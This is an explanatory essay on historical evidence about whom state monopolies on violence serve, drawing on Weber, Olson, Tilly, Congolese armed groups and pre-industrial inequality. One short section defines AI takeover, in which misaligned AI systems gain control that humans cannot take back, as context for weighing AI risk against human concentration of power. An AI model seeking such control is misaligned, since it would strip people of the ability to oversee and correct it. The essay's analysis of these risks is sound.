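# Whom state power serves: the historical evidence on monopolies on violence, and its use in judging the risk from AI

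## What a monopoly on violence is and how to tell whom it serves

A monopoly on violence is one organisation's successful claim to be the only one that may use force in a territory or authorise others to use it. The German sociologist Max Weber made this the mark of a state, and much of political science has followed him. In practice it consists of police, courts, prisons and an army, and a rule that nobody else may do what they do. Political thinkers have long disagreed about who benefits. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that the subjects do, because without a common power over them they would live in constant fear of one another. Others argue that those who control the force use it chiefly to get rich and stay in office. There are historical examples of both, so it is more useful to ask how often each happens and under what conditions.

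In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) argued that no one can define the state by its purposes, because some government has taken on almost every task and no task has belonged only to governments. He defined the state by its means, as a community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. By "legitimate" he meant that people consider the force legitimate, whether or not it is. Force need not be the state's usual way of ruling, and private bodies may still use it as far as the state permits. Because the definition concerns only means, it fits both a government that protects everyone under it and one that robs them.

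Weber also sketched how such monopolies arose. Feudal vassals brought their own weapons to war and paid for the courts in their own districts. Princes gradually took these means away from vassals and other independent powers, until no official personally owned the money they paid out or the weapons they controlled. The economist Mancur Olson and the sociologist Charles Tilly later proposed explanations for why armed groups settle down and start taxing.

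### Force, capacity and accountability

A government's monopoly on force, its ability to run services such as schools, and its rulers' accountability are separate properties, though people often treat them as one and call it "state power". A government can have a monopoly on force but be unable to run a school system, or run excellent schools while its rulers answer to nobody.

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, split the phrase in two. *Despotic power* is what a ruling elite may do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. *Infrastructural power* is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the territory. A Chinese or Roman emperor had nearly unlimited despotic power, and anyone close at hand could lose their head on a whim, but people out of the emperor's sight were hard to get at. A modern democracy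 is the reverse. It taxes income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, yet its leaders do not dare to kill or expropriate their opponents. Crossing the two kinds of power gives Mann's four types of state:

| | Weak reach into society | Strong reach into society |
|---|---|---|
| **Rulers must negotiate** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
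| **Rulers need not negotiate** | Imperial: Egypt, Assyria, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

States' reach has grown over the long run, helped by literacy, coinage and faster transport. On Mann's reading, despotism has risen and fallen. Some Mesopotamian city-states were non-despotic before 3000 BC, and so were various Greek cities and medieval republics later. If he is right, states do not simply become more despotic as they become more capable. But Mann conceded that a state with more reach makes more binding rules, and so is more likely to dominate individuals and marginal minorities. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) adds that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime.

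Political scientists who measure states make similar distinctions. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman define state capacity as the ability to perform a few core functions: defending against outsiders, keeping internal order, providing the basic infrastructure of an economy and raising revenue. They exclude despotic power because it concerns who takes part in decisions. They also think a monopoly on force is too narrow a test of a modern state, but their index still includes the ability to coerce, along with the abilities to tax and administer.

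The Transformation Index (BTI), a survey of 137 countries, also has separate ten-point scales for the monopoly on force, basic administration, free elections and the separation of powers (Bertelsmann Stiftung, *BTI 2026 Codebook for Country Assessments*, 2024). A country gets full marks for its monopoly on force if no guerrilla group, mafia or clan competes with the state anywhere, however badly the state behaves. *Repression meets resistance* (Donner, Hartmann and Plate, 2026) found that under unbroken autocratic rule the monopoly on force had become slightly more complete in recent years, while the score for public services fell by 0.42 points over a decade. Services fell almost as much in unbroken democracies, by 0.41 points, so the decline is not specific to autocracies. But services score two points lower in autocracies than in democracies. Even so, three autocracies (Singapore, Qatar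 and the United Arab Emirates) kept the top score for services and administration throughout the decade.

### The holders and their interests

No ruler can carry out orders alone. Weber thought that officials obey partly because they accept the ruler's authority, but that their fear of losing pay and honour is decisive. The ruler therefore shares the monopoly on violence with senior officials and the supporters he or she needs to stay in power.

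Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020) made the idea precise in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* by defining two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone with an institutional say in choosing leaders, and the *winning coalition* is the smallest set of people whose support the incumbent needs to stay in power. A leader with a small coalition can keep it loyal with private goods, such as contracts or well-paid posts, and neglect everyone else. With a large coalition, separate favours for each member cost too much, so policies that benefit the public become a cheaper way to keep its support.

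Writers usually assume that those who hold a monopoly on violence want wealth and to stay in power. Weber added the enjoyment of prestige and the wish to serve a cause. Ideology makes it harder to tell whom a ruler serves, because a ruler who lives modestly may still sacrifice subjects to a doctrine, and examining the ruler's wealth would not reveal this.

Rulers' personal safety gets less attention than it should. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) compiled data on 2,130 leaders in 164 countries from 1919 to 2003, including what happened to them within a year of losing office. Of those who left by their country's normal rules, such as elections or term limits, 8 per cent suffered exile, prison or death. Of those removed by a coup, a revolt or other irregular means, 80 per cent did: 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison and 18 per cent died. This is a correlation, and some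 leaders who provoked a coup may have faced punishment anyway. But a ruler who sees a coup coming has a strong reason to use the state's force against it. The danger looks smaller when regular departures are counted too. Democratic Audit (2016) reported that 6.5 per cent of rulers leaving power in non-Western countries since 1989 had gone to jail and 2 per cent had died by violence.

Goemans describes how such fear can shape policy. In 1978 Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, faced a failing economy and a revolt by army units, and sent soldiers into Tanzania in pursuit of the rebels. Contemporaries thought his main aim was to deal with the threat from his own army. After Tanzanian forces retook the area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers, whom their commanders judged to be executed mutineers.

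### How strong a claim

The claim that a monopoly on violence serves its holders has three versions that differ in strength, and people can easily present evidence for a weak version as if it supported a strong one.

The weakest version of the claim is that those who hold the monopoly take some **private benefit** from it. Weber thought that even wealthy ruling groups with no need of a salary had always lived off politics in some way. A counterexample would be a group of rulers who lived no better in office than they could have lived outside it. Even if no such group exists, that tells us little about whom state power serves, since a surgeon also lives off patients, who may be glad of the arrangement.

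A stronger claim is that holders of the monopoly **bend policy** in their own favour, to their subjects' detriment. This claim would be weaker if rulers with a secure monopoly spent heavily on things most households can use, or if their subjects fared no worse than comparable people beyond the state's reach. Blanton and Fargher (2009), in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, looked for that kind of spending. They scored 30 states on public goods such as roads, water supplies and public safety, on the quality of administration, and on controls over the ruler. Ming China, classical Athens and the Lozi kingdom in southern Africa scored near the top, while Tokugawa Japan was among the lowest. Among the Lozi, the leading councillor was always a commoner, and was the one council member expected to rebuke the king in private.

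Much of the difference was associated with how states raised revenue. States that relied wholly or largely on taxes from a broad population provided more public goods than states that relied on royal estates, conquest or control of trade. Thirty cases cannot prove that the source of revenue caused the difference, but the pattern fits a conditional version of the claim, that those who hold a monopoly on violence serve themselves when they can safely ignore taxpayers.

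Athens can also appear on either side of the argument, depending on the measure used. The essay *A predatory democracy?* defines predatory rule as a tendency to maximise state revenue, within the limits of the rulers' bargaining power and the costs of collection. It finds such rule in democratic Athens, where politicians bargained with the poor majority. High revenue alone is little evidence of whom a state serves, because that also depends on who paid and how the money was spent.

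**Entrenchment** is the use of power to make losing that power less likely. The strongest claim is that holders of power do this until their position is practically permanent. Regular losses of power would count against this claim, above all if leaders who had removed the limits on their rule lost office as often as leaders who had not. In Goemans's data, 1,319 of the 2,130 leaders, about 62 per cent, left office in a regular manner. Donner and colleagues report that Botswana's ruling party, in government since independence in 1966, lost an election and that its president conceded. They also note that governments in Bangladesh and Syria fell soon after unfree elections had seemed to secure them. Early states could also be short-lived. Eurozine's *The use and uselessness of agricultural revolutions* reports that the Qin dynasty in China lasted barely fifteen years.

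These examples don't refute the claim, because a leader can leave while the group stays in power. Cambodia's Hun Sen handed the premiership to his son, Hun Manet, which a count of individual leaders would record as a regular exit. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) concludes that executive power is easier to increase than to reduce again. Brazil and Poland have both begun to restore democratic checks, but neither has regained its earlier level of the rule of law. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) finds that the longer a leader rules, the more public goods and freedoms shrink and the more of what the leader hands out goes to private rewards, although the size of the winning coalition had a larger effect than time in office. This evidence supports a tendency towards entrenchment, but no past case can establish that entrenchment is permanent.

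### Why the evidence is hard to read

Judging how much a state harmed its subjects requires knowing how they would have lived without it. The political scientist James C. Scott pressed this point in *Against the Grain* (2017), a history of the earliest states. A review of the book, LSE (2017), summarised skeletal evidence that settled people who depended on grain were smaller and less well nourished than hunter-gatherers. But this evidence compares diets and ways of life, so it cannot isolate the effect of having a ruler. Scott also suggested, in a passage quoted by Callahan (2018) in *The "collapse" of early states*, that the collapse of a state did not necessarily mean a fall in population or health, and may have left people better off. Present-day foragers cannot show what life without states was like either. According to a passage reproduced by gaddeswarup (2017) in *some links to james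 c scott*, states and their militias have already reshaped the places where such people live, including Papua New Guinea.

Rulers and their scribes also produced much of the written record. Scott remarks, in an extract in No Tech Magazine's *Praising Collapse* (2023), that there are splendid documentaries on Old Kingdom Egypt and none on the obscure period that followed it. Writing was a tool of government, so where the state's rule ended, the documents often ended too. The resulting bias can favor the state or count against it. Royal inscriptions present the king in a flattering light, while tax lists record what officials took and may leave out any protection people got in return.

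Blanton and Fargher could study only states that left enough evidence behind. They spent nearly a year finding suitable ones, and had to leave out Central Asia for lack of information. A government that keeps good records probably also builds more roads than one that doesn't, so their sample may make pre-modern states as a whole look better than they were. The Transformation Index excludes fully consolidated democracies and countries with a million people or fewer, which probably makes the contrast between democracy and autocracy look smaller than it is.

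Notorious cases cause the opposite problem. King Leopold's Congo and Stalin's Soviet Union are famous because of what their rulers did, so a list of such regimes cannot show how common they are. Amin's war, likewise, illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs. Measuring frequency requires choosing a *reference class*, the set of past cases comparable to the one in question, before looking at outcomes, and then counting how many cases had the outcome. This gives a *base rate*, the frequency of an event in that set. Goemans did this by starting from all leaders in the period. The base rate still depends on the choice of class, and would be very different for all leaders, all autocrats and all states that ever existed.

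### Why people who weigh AI risks cite this history

*Superintelligence* means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A *misaligned* AI pursues goals that its makers and the public did not intend. In an *AI takeover*, misaligned systems gain control that humans cannot take back. In a *human takeover*, one person or a small group gains such control using AI that obeys them.

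No society has lived through an AI takeover, but there are thousands of years of evidence about rulers with armies. People who compare the two dangers, such as Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, therefore turn to history to judge the human one. The comparison matters for policy because one possible safeguard against misaligned AI is to put the most powerful systems under a single authority, which would then hold a new kind of monopoly. Some people fear that authority more than the AI because rulers have a long record of abuse. Others answer that a danger without precedent may still be larger. People in this debate also draw on political science. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, has an entry on *selectorate theory* that lists rules for staying in power, such as keeping the winning coalition small and paying its members just enough to stay loyal. Those rules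 apply to rulers who need other people's help, but an obedient AI might replace much of that help.

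## Why armed groups settle down and tax

Weber's account of princes taking weapons and courts away from their vassals doesn't explain why armed men would want to govern people rather than rob them and move on. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, found an answer while reading about the Chinese warlords of the 1920s. These men taxed heavily, kept much of the money and had no claim to legitimacy. Yet most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently much preferred him to the travelling bandits his army suppressed.

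A *roving bandit* gains nothing by leaving a family enough to plant next year's crop, because somebody else will steal the harvest. A *stationary bandit*, who holds one territory and keeps other thieves out, can collect from future harvests too. Such a ruler benefits from taking only part of what people produce, so that they keep producing. The ruler also benefits from stopping subjects from killing one another, since every murder means one fewer taxpayer.

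Olson thought that nearly all governments of large populations began this way. In a band of fifty or a hundred people, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace, so the families can agree to keep it. In a society of a million, anyone who works for public order bears the full burden of that work but gets only about a millionth of the benefit. Olson added that nobody had found a large society whose members established order by agreement.

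### The tax rate a ruler would choose

An example with invented numbers shows how much self-interest limits what a ruler takes. Suppose a territory would produce 100 units a year if nobody stole anything, and people work less the more they expect to lose. If the thief or ruler takes a share t, output is 100(1 − t).

Suppose output is 100(1 − t), where t is the tax rate. Roving bandits take whatever they find, so t = 1. They may get one good harvest, but output falls to zero once people expect the raids. A stationary bandit collects 100t(1 − t) every year. That sum grows until the tax rate reaches one half and then shrinks, because a higher rate no longer makes up for the lost output. The ruler therefore picks t = 1/2, which gives an output of 50, split equally between ruler and subjects. Everyone is better off than under the roving bandits, even if the ruler doesn't care about the subjects.

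The subjects would still choose a lower rate than the ruler does, and in this example they would choose zero because protection costs nothing. In practice they would want to pay for courts and soldiers, but not for the ruler's surplus. The ruler also spends too little on their behalf. A ruler who receives half of any extra output will pay for a road only if it adds at least two units of output for each unit it costs, and so will not build one that adds one and a half.

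McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, made the argument formal and compared autocrats with rulers who also earn money in the ordinary economy. To add this to the example, suppose that the ruling group earns a share s of all private income and pays the same tax as everyone else. Its total income is

100t(1 − t) + 100s(1 − t)²

The first part is tax revenue, and the second is what the group keeps of its own earnings. A higher tax now eats into those earnings. The group's income is highest where 1 − 2t − 2s(1 − t) = 0, which gives

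t = (1 − 2s) / (2(1 − s))

| | Tax rate | Output | Tax revenue | Rulers' own earnings after tax | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roving bandits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary bandit, s = 0 | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Ruling group, s = 1/4 | 1/3 | 66.7 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Ruling group, s = 1/2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Once the group earns half of all private income, it does best by taking nothing through taxes. McGuire and Olson call such a stake "super-encompassing". They proved that a majority with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods.

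A majority of voters taxes less than an autocrat out of self-interest, because it earns a good part of the country's income and heavier taxes would hurt it. By the same reasoning, a lobby within a democracy that earns one per cent of national income has reason to keep taking until the damage to society is a hundred times its own gain. Olson therefore warned against concluding that real democracies always redistribute less than dictatorships.

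The model is probably too favourable to autocrats, because it leaves out what they must do to stay in power. McGuire's *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (2015) spells out the assumptions of a later version, in which a united government holds power indefinitely and spends nothing on keeping it. Real rulers must pay soldiers and the supporters they need to stay in power. McGuire also showed that heavy taxation can shrink the economy so much that the government invests more in public works to recover some of the loss. A ruler's roads and canals may therefore be weaker evidence of restraint in taxing than they seem.

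How long a ruler expects to stay in power matters as much as the tax rate. Suppose a herd of cattle is worth 100 and would yield 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to stay for thirty years will tax the herd, and one who expects to last five years will seize it. No court can hold an autocrat to a promise not to seize property, so people invest less even under a patient one. Olson thought subjects had good reason to be sincere when they wished their king a long life. The king's son was almost never the ablest candidate, but hereditary succession could still help subjects, because a king who expected his son to inherit would care about the country's later output. A threat to a ruler's position can therefore make the ruler treat subjects worse.

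The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that the argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and he gave Stalin and Mao as counter-examples. Olson had partly answered this by writing that autocrats harm their societies most through their desire for military power, prestige and territory. A ruler who wants these things still needs revenue, and so has a reason to protect production. But the theory predicts very little about rulers who will give up revenue for a doctrine or who destroy productive subjects out of fear.

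### Protection rackets

In Olson's story the ruler keeps away bandits who are a real danger, but sometimes the ruler creates the danger. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly 1985) defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. A government fits this definition if it taxes its subjects for protection against enemies it invented or provoked, or if its own police and tax collectors are the largest threat to the subjects' livelihoods. A government is a legitimate protector if it charges a fair price to shield people from dangers it has little control over. The subjects in the worked example, who keep half their output, may therefore be better off than under anarchy but worse off than if their ruler had not started a war.

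Tilly separated four things that states do with organised force:

- *War making* is removing rivals outside the ruler's territory.
- *State making* is removing rivals inside it.
- *Protection* is removing the enemies of the ruler's clients, who in early modern Europe were typically landlords, armed retainers and churchmen.
- *Extraction* is getting the means to do the other three.

Each activity tended to strengthen the others. A king who wanted to fight needed money, so he needed tax collectors and had to deal with the local lords who stood in their way. In England the Tudors broke up the great lords' private armies and demolished their fortresses, and Richelieu began the same work in France in the 1620s. The tax offices and courts that rulers needed for their wars remained afterwards, and so did much of the taxation. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the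 Napoleonic Wars, and European states' taxes rarely fell back to their old level after a war. On this account, rulers wanted to beat their competitors, and the modern state was largely a by-product that nobody had set out to build.

Tilly borrowed a scheme from the economic historian Frederic Lane to separate the cost of protection from the profit on it. If a prince can hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million, the remaining 25 million is *tribute*. Some subjects may still gain. A merchant who pays 10 pounds for safe access to world markets, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15, has a 5-pound advantage over them. The size of the tribute depends on who effectively owns the government. Citizens would keep both costs and tribute low. A monarch would push tribute as high as possible, and officers running the state for themselves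 would do the same while also raising their own wages.

Tilly argues by analogy from a few centuries of European history, and says his essay has "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". But he points out, as Olson's account of the bandit does not, that subjects can fight back, and that European rulers who met strong resistance conceded rights, courts and assemblies.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

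Both theories are difficult to test, because most records come from states that already exist. Eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo is one of the few places where researchers could observe states forming. The government lost control of much of the region in the 1990s, and armed groups set up their own governments. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) describes one of these groups, the NDC-R. In 2017 it had 2,377 fighters and administrators and controlled 108 villages. It took censuses, collected a monthly poll tax from 38,480 adults, punished theft and tax evasion, and had its own anthem. It set its tax on business turnover at 10 per cent to compete with the Congolese government's rate.

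To find out when armed groups settle down and tax, Sánchez de la Sierra and ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites, year by year from 1995 to 2013. The surveyors spent a week in each village. They trained elders and people from the mining trade to compile a local history, then checked it against private interviews with six to eight randomly chosen households. The data still depend on people's memories, in some cases of events more than fifteen years earlier.

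Two jumps in world prices made it possible to separate cause from effect. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which needed a metal ore called coltan, and speculation drove the ore's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose after 2006, reaching up to six times its earlier level by 2012. Congo produces far too little gold to move the world price. It had a larger share of the coltan market, about 12 per cent in 2000, but events abroad caused that year's spike.

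The comparison is useful because miners can hide gold but not coltan. A coltan miner digs roughly 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry the ore out on foot in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can block the path, inspect the sacks and take a share. A gold miner typically finds between 0.1 and 10 grams a day and can hide it by swallowing it.

When coltan became more valuable, armed groups took control of the coltan mines, set up customs posts at the exits and provided security. When gold became more valuable, they settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent their money, and charged miners for permission to work. They also introduced poll taxes and market taxes in those villages, with officials and courts to support them. During the coltan boom, by contrast, groups dismantled tax offices and courts in coltan villages. A customs post needs very few clerks,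 and Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that the groups moved their limited resources to whatever paid best.

The effects were moderate. Sánchez de la Sierra combined taxation, control and security at the mines into one index, and control and security in the villages into another. Doubling the US coltan price raised the mine index by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised the village index by 0.33. The coltan effect was concentrated near airstrips, where traders fly the ore out, while distance from an airstrip made no difference for gold, as one would expect if groups were following taxable wealth. The process was violent, and in 2000 the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 for gold areas.

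Something similar may have happened in Europe. The historian Gabriel Ardant, whom both Sánchez de la Sierra and Tilly cite, observed that England could tax large flows of trade at its ports with a small staff, while the French crown had to tax transactions inland, using poll taxes, tolls and a much bigger organisation.

Whether villagers gained depended on which group settled in their village. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by cattle purchases, migration into the village, and weddings, which are expensive where the groom's family pays a bride price. A militia's presence raised the welfare index by 0.24 standard deviations compared with having no stationary bandit. Units of the Congolese army running private protection rackets raised it by 0.32. Groups tied to foreign interests, the most common type at 37 per cent of the 615 episodes in the data, brought no measurable gain.

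Armed groups may pick villages that are already getting richer. To address this, Sánchez de la Sierra controlled for mineral prices and looked for signs of improvement before the groups arrived, finding none. He also made a check using a 2003 peace agreement under which many groups left their villages. These checks make it more likely that the effect is real, at least for militias and the army.

The study attributes the difference to the militias and army units having some mission to look after the population, which the foreign-linked groups lacked.

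The numbers only partly fit that explanation. Regional militias produced most of the militia gain, yet villagers regarded them as legitimate in only 20 per cent of episodes, barely more than the 17 per cent for foreign-linked groups. Villagers regarded village militias as legitimate in 75 per cent of episodes, but these militias brought no clear gain, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone. Strength seems to matter as well as good intentions, but it cannot be enough by itself, since some of the foreign-linked groups were among the strongest in the region.

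### What rebels did when they could no longer tax

Olson's claim about time horizons needs a different test, in which a group loses its hold on a territory but keeps its weapons. In *On the Ends of the State*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021) found such a case, the FDLR, in the same survey data. Former Rwandan soldiers and militia members created this armed group after taking part in the 1994 genocide. It had weak ties to the Congolese population and a reputation for extreme brutality, so goodwill probably doesn't explain any restraint it showed.

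By 2008 the FDLR controlled almost the whole chiefdom of Basile, an area of about 3,100 square kilometres. It taxed every village in the sample there and ran courts in 94 per cent of them. Poll taxes brought in about $500 per village a year, six times what it made from pillage. Armed groups of any kind attacked 6 per cent of these villages in a year, compared with 12 per cent elsewhere. Yet people considered security effective in 22 per cent of FDLR villages, compared with 38 per cent of the others.

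In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations sent 30,000 soldiers against the FDLR, which had about 6,000. They drove it into a nearby forest but could not guard every village. The FDLR could no longer return month after month to collect taxes, but it could still raid a village at night in 30 to 60 minutes. The share of these villages that it taxed fell from 100 per cent in 2008 to 10 per cent in 2011, while the share that it pillaged rose from 5 to 34 per cent. Relative to the change in other villages, attacks intended as pillage rose by 21 percentage points from a base of 6 per cent. The value stolen rose by an estimated $371 per village a year, but this estimate is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

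Henn and colleagues tested several other explanations. If the raids had been part of the war with the army, attempts to reconquer territory should have increased, and they did not. FDLR units elsewhere did not pillage significantly more, which is evidence against a group-wide change of policy or breakdown of discipline. Attacks that villagers took to be punishment rose by only 4 points, which could not be distinguished from chance. Other armed groups did not attack more often.

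The change is striking, but it comes from about 18 villages and a single military operation. The operation took away the FDLR's income and its future in the villages at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the group pillaged because its time horizon had shortened or because it needed the income. The 2025 version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, describes the cause more simply as the loss of the ability to tax. It also reports that pillage did not rise when the government negotiated with rebels instead, but that negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

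Armed groups may also govern to protect income from sources other than taxes. Gang leaders in Medellín, Colombia, told Lessing, Blattman and colleagues that they rule neighbourhoods to protect their drug income from the police, since an orderly and loyal neighbourhood means fewer raids and arrests. Boundary changes in 1987 left some blocks closer to state security forces than others. Over the following three decades, the stronger state presence on the closer blocks led gangs to govern more there, mainly where there was most drug money to protect.

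### The first states

Modern militias are an imperfect guide to the rulers of 5,000 years ago. They have automatic rifles and access to world markets, and the NDC-R's tax tokens resemble those of the Belgian colonial government. Archaeology provides more direct evidence, which Sánchez de la Sierra reads as suggesting that state functions first appeared when an armed elite, often foreign, set out to tax output it could see. But battles leave few traces in the ground, and two groups of economists have since reached different conclusions from statistical evidence.

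Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali, in *The Origin of the State* (2022), argued that hierarchy depended on how easily a ruler could take the crop. Cereals ripen together and have to be stored, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Farmers can leave cassava and many other roots in the ground until they need them, and the roots rot soon after harvest. The economists compared hierarchy in societies around the world, measured by the number of levels of authority above the local community. Because a state might make its farmers grow grain, they estimated the effect of cereals from the cereal and root yields that local soil and climate allow, which rulers don't control. They found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, but found no similar effect from more productive land.

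In *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023), Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring looked instead at southern Iraq, where rivers sometimes changed course. Farmers beside a river could water their own fields. When the river moved away, they needed canals, which took many households to build, and until they had them the land offered little to steal. If governments began as a way to extract wealth, they should have become less likely in such places. But in archaeological data, they found that states were more likely to form where a river had moved away, and that people there dug canals and communities paid tribute. They concluded that the first governments helped extended households to cooperate.

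The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Mayshar and colleagues explain why hierarchies arose in some farming regions and not in others. Allen and colleagues compare places within one region where farmers grew grain throughout, so the crop cannot account for the differences they found.

The disagreement is over motives, and neither study settles it. A stationary bandit would also build a canal if it raised taxable output by enough, and a canal is most valuable where the fields have just dried up. The Iraqi evidence is therefore strong evidence against the theory that rulers simply went where there was most to take, but much weaker evidence against the theory that they invested in order to tax. Similarly, households that had agreed on a common government would have found grain a convenient way to pay for it. Olson's reasoning allows for such an agreement among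 a small number of household heads who each had a large stake in the canal. It gives much less reason to expect that the arrangement stayed voluntary once the government ruled many thousands of people.

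## What rulers and their allies have taken

The motives of the first rulers are probably lost, but economists have estimated how much income the people at the top received in some later societies. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. It is a poor guide to how severely an elite exploited a poor country, because where most people are close to starving, an elite can't take much more without killing the people it lives off. The Gini therefore stays modest however ruthless the elite is.

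Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, allowed for this by calculating the highest Gini each society could have reached while leaving everybody enough to survive. They call this maximum the *inequality possibility frontier*. The *extraction ratio* is the measured Gini divided by this maximum.

### How close pre-industrial elites came to the limit

Suppose survival costs s per person and average income is α times s. A share ε of the population belongs to the elite, and everyone else gets exactly s. The elite then receives a share (α − 1 + ε)/α of all income. With two classes and no inequality inside either, the Gini is the elite's share of income minus its share of the population, so the highest possible Gini is

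G* = (α − 1 + ε)/α − ε = (1 − ε)(α − 1)/α

If the elite is tiny, the highest Gini possible while everyone still has a subsistence income is roughly (α − 1)/α, where α is average income divided by subsistence income. If average income is twice subsistence, the maximum is about 0.5, so a measured Gini of 0.4 gives an extraction ratio of 0.8. If average income is fifty times subsistence, the maximum is 0.98, and the same Gini gives a ratio of only 0.41.

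The ceiling on inequality rises quickly when a society is just above subsistence. Milanovic and his co-authors imagine 100 people who each need 10 units to live. If they produce 1,050 units in total, one rich person can have at most 60, which gives a Gini below 0.05. If they produce 2,000, the rich person can have 1,010, which gives a Gini of 0.495.

The three economists applied the measure to 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947. Eighteen of the estimates come from social tables, which list the size and average income of each class in a society. Gregory King's table for England in 1688, for example, has 31 classes, from paupers to lords. The other ten come from occupational censuses, tax records and a survey of spending. The extraction ratio averaged 77 per cent and ranged from 48 to 113 per cent.

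| | Average income (multiple of subsistence) | Measured Gini | Highest possible Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 75% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 57% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 113% |
| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Java, 1924 | 3.0 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 48% |
| United States, 2000 | 78 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 40% |

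These societies had an average Gini of 0.46, not much higher than the 0.41 average for the countries that now occupy the same land. But their extraction ratio was much higher, at 77 per cent compared with 44 per cent. Rome and the United States have nearly the same Gini, but Rome's elite took most of the much smaller amount that was available to take.

A ratio above 100 per cent should not last long, because people who cannot subsist die. Four societies were at or above this limit: Mughal India, New Spain (roughly today's Mexico and its neighbours), the Maghreb in 1880 and Kenya in 1927. Milanovic and colleagues classify all four as colonies. They suggest that the figures reflect either measurement error or people who survived below subsistence for a while by borrowing or selling their possessions.

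Measurement error is a serious possibility. The tables for China and New Spain have only three classes, while the Tuscan census of 1427 covers almost 10,000 households. The ratio also depends heavily on the assumed cost of survival, which is 300 dollars a year at 1990 prices. The economic historian Angus Maddison used 400, which allows for a little more than physical needs. With his figure, Rome's ratio would rise from 75 per cent to about 107. The gap between poor agrarian societies and rich modern ones is large enough to remain despite such changes, but these numbers are too uncertain to rank Rome against Peru.

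A more basic problem with using the ratio to judge rulers is that it counts all unequal income, whether from taxes, rents, trade or bribes. Many of the richest people in an agrarian society were landlords, and in early modern Europe they were typical clients of the rulers whose protection Tilly described. Some of their income therefore depended on the state's force, but the social tables don't show how much.

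The ratio can fall without an elite taking less. In England and Wales the ratio fell from 69 per cent in 1290 to 55 per cent in 1759, while the Gini rose from 0.37 to 0.46. The country had become richer, so the ceiling on inequality rose faster than inequality did. The same effect explains much of the low American figure.

A selfish elite would usually stop short of the ceiling, because taking more raises the risk of revolt and the cost of policing. Olson's revenue-maximising ruler also holds back because overtaxed subjects produce less. An average of 77 per cent is therefore high. It fits the claim that pre-industrial elites took most of what they could, though it cannot show how much of this was due to their control of the army.

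### Rubber in the Congo

In the Congo Free State, it is clearer who used force and who profited. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it as a personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1891 and 1892 he declared the land and its raw materials state property, then leased large areas to private companies. Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, studied the two largest rubber concessions, Abir and Anversoise. The state was to receive 2 per cent of the companies' profits, and Leopold was the majority stakeholder in both companies.

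The companies had a monopoly on rubber inside their borders and their own militias, and they could call on the colonial army if villagers resisted. Men had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks as a tax. Around one post, Baringa, this took about ten days out of every fourteen. The European agents' pay depended on how much rubber they collected, and their sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed people who fell short. They also took families hostage. Village chiefs had to enforce the quotas or be replaced. In July 1902, the companies' prisons around one post held 44 chiefs.

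Abir and Anversoise had nearly exhausted the natural rubber by 1905 and left in 1906, although their contracts ran for 30 and 50 years. On Olson's reasoning, an armed group that expects to stay that long should look after what it taxes, but that incentive disappears if what it taxes will soon lose its value. This is one likely reason the companies took the rubber so quickly. Congo's strong position in the rubber market was not going to last, because plantations elsewhere were about to produce far more.

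Lowes and Montero measured the lasting damage by comparing villages just inside and just outside the concessions' borders. Officials had drawn the borders along river basins when Europeans knew little of the interior, and they cut across ethnic groups and match no modern boundary. The villages on either side should therefore have been alike before 1892. In health surveys from 2007 and 2014, people just inside the borders had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than those just outside, in a region where the average was about five. They were also about 26 per cent less wealthy, and the women and children were shorter for their age.

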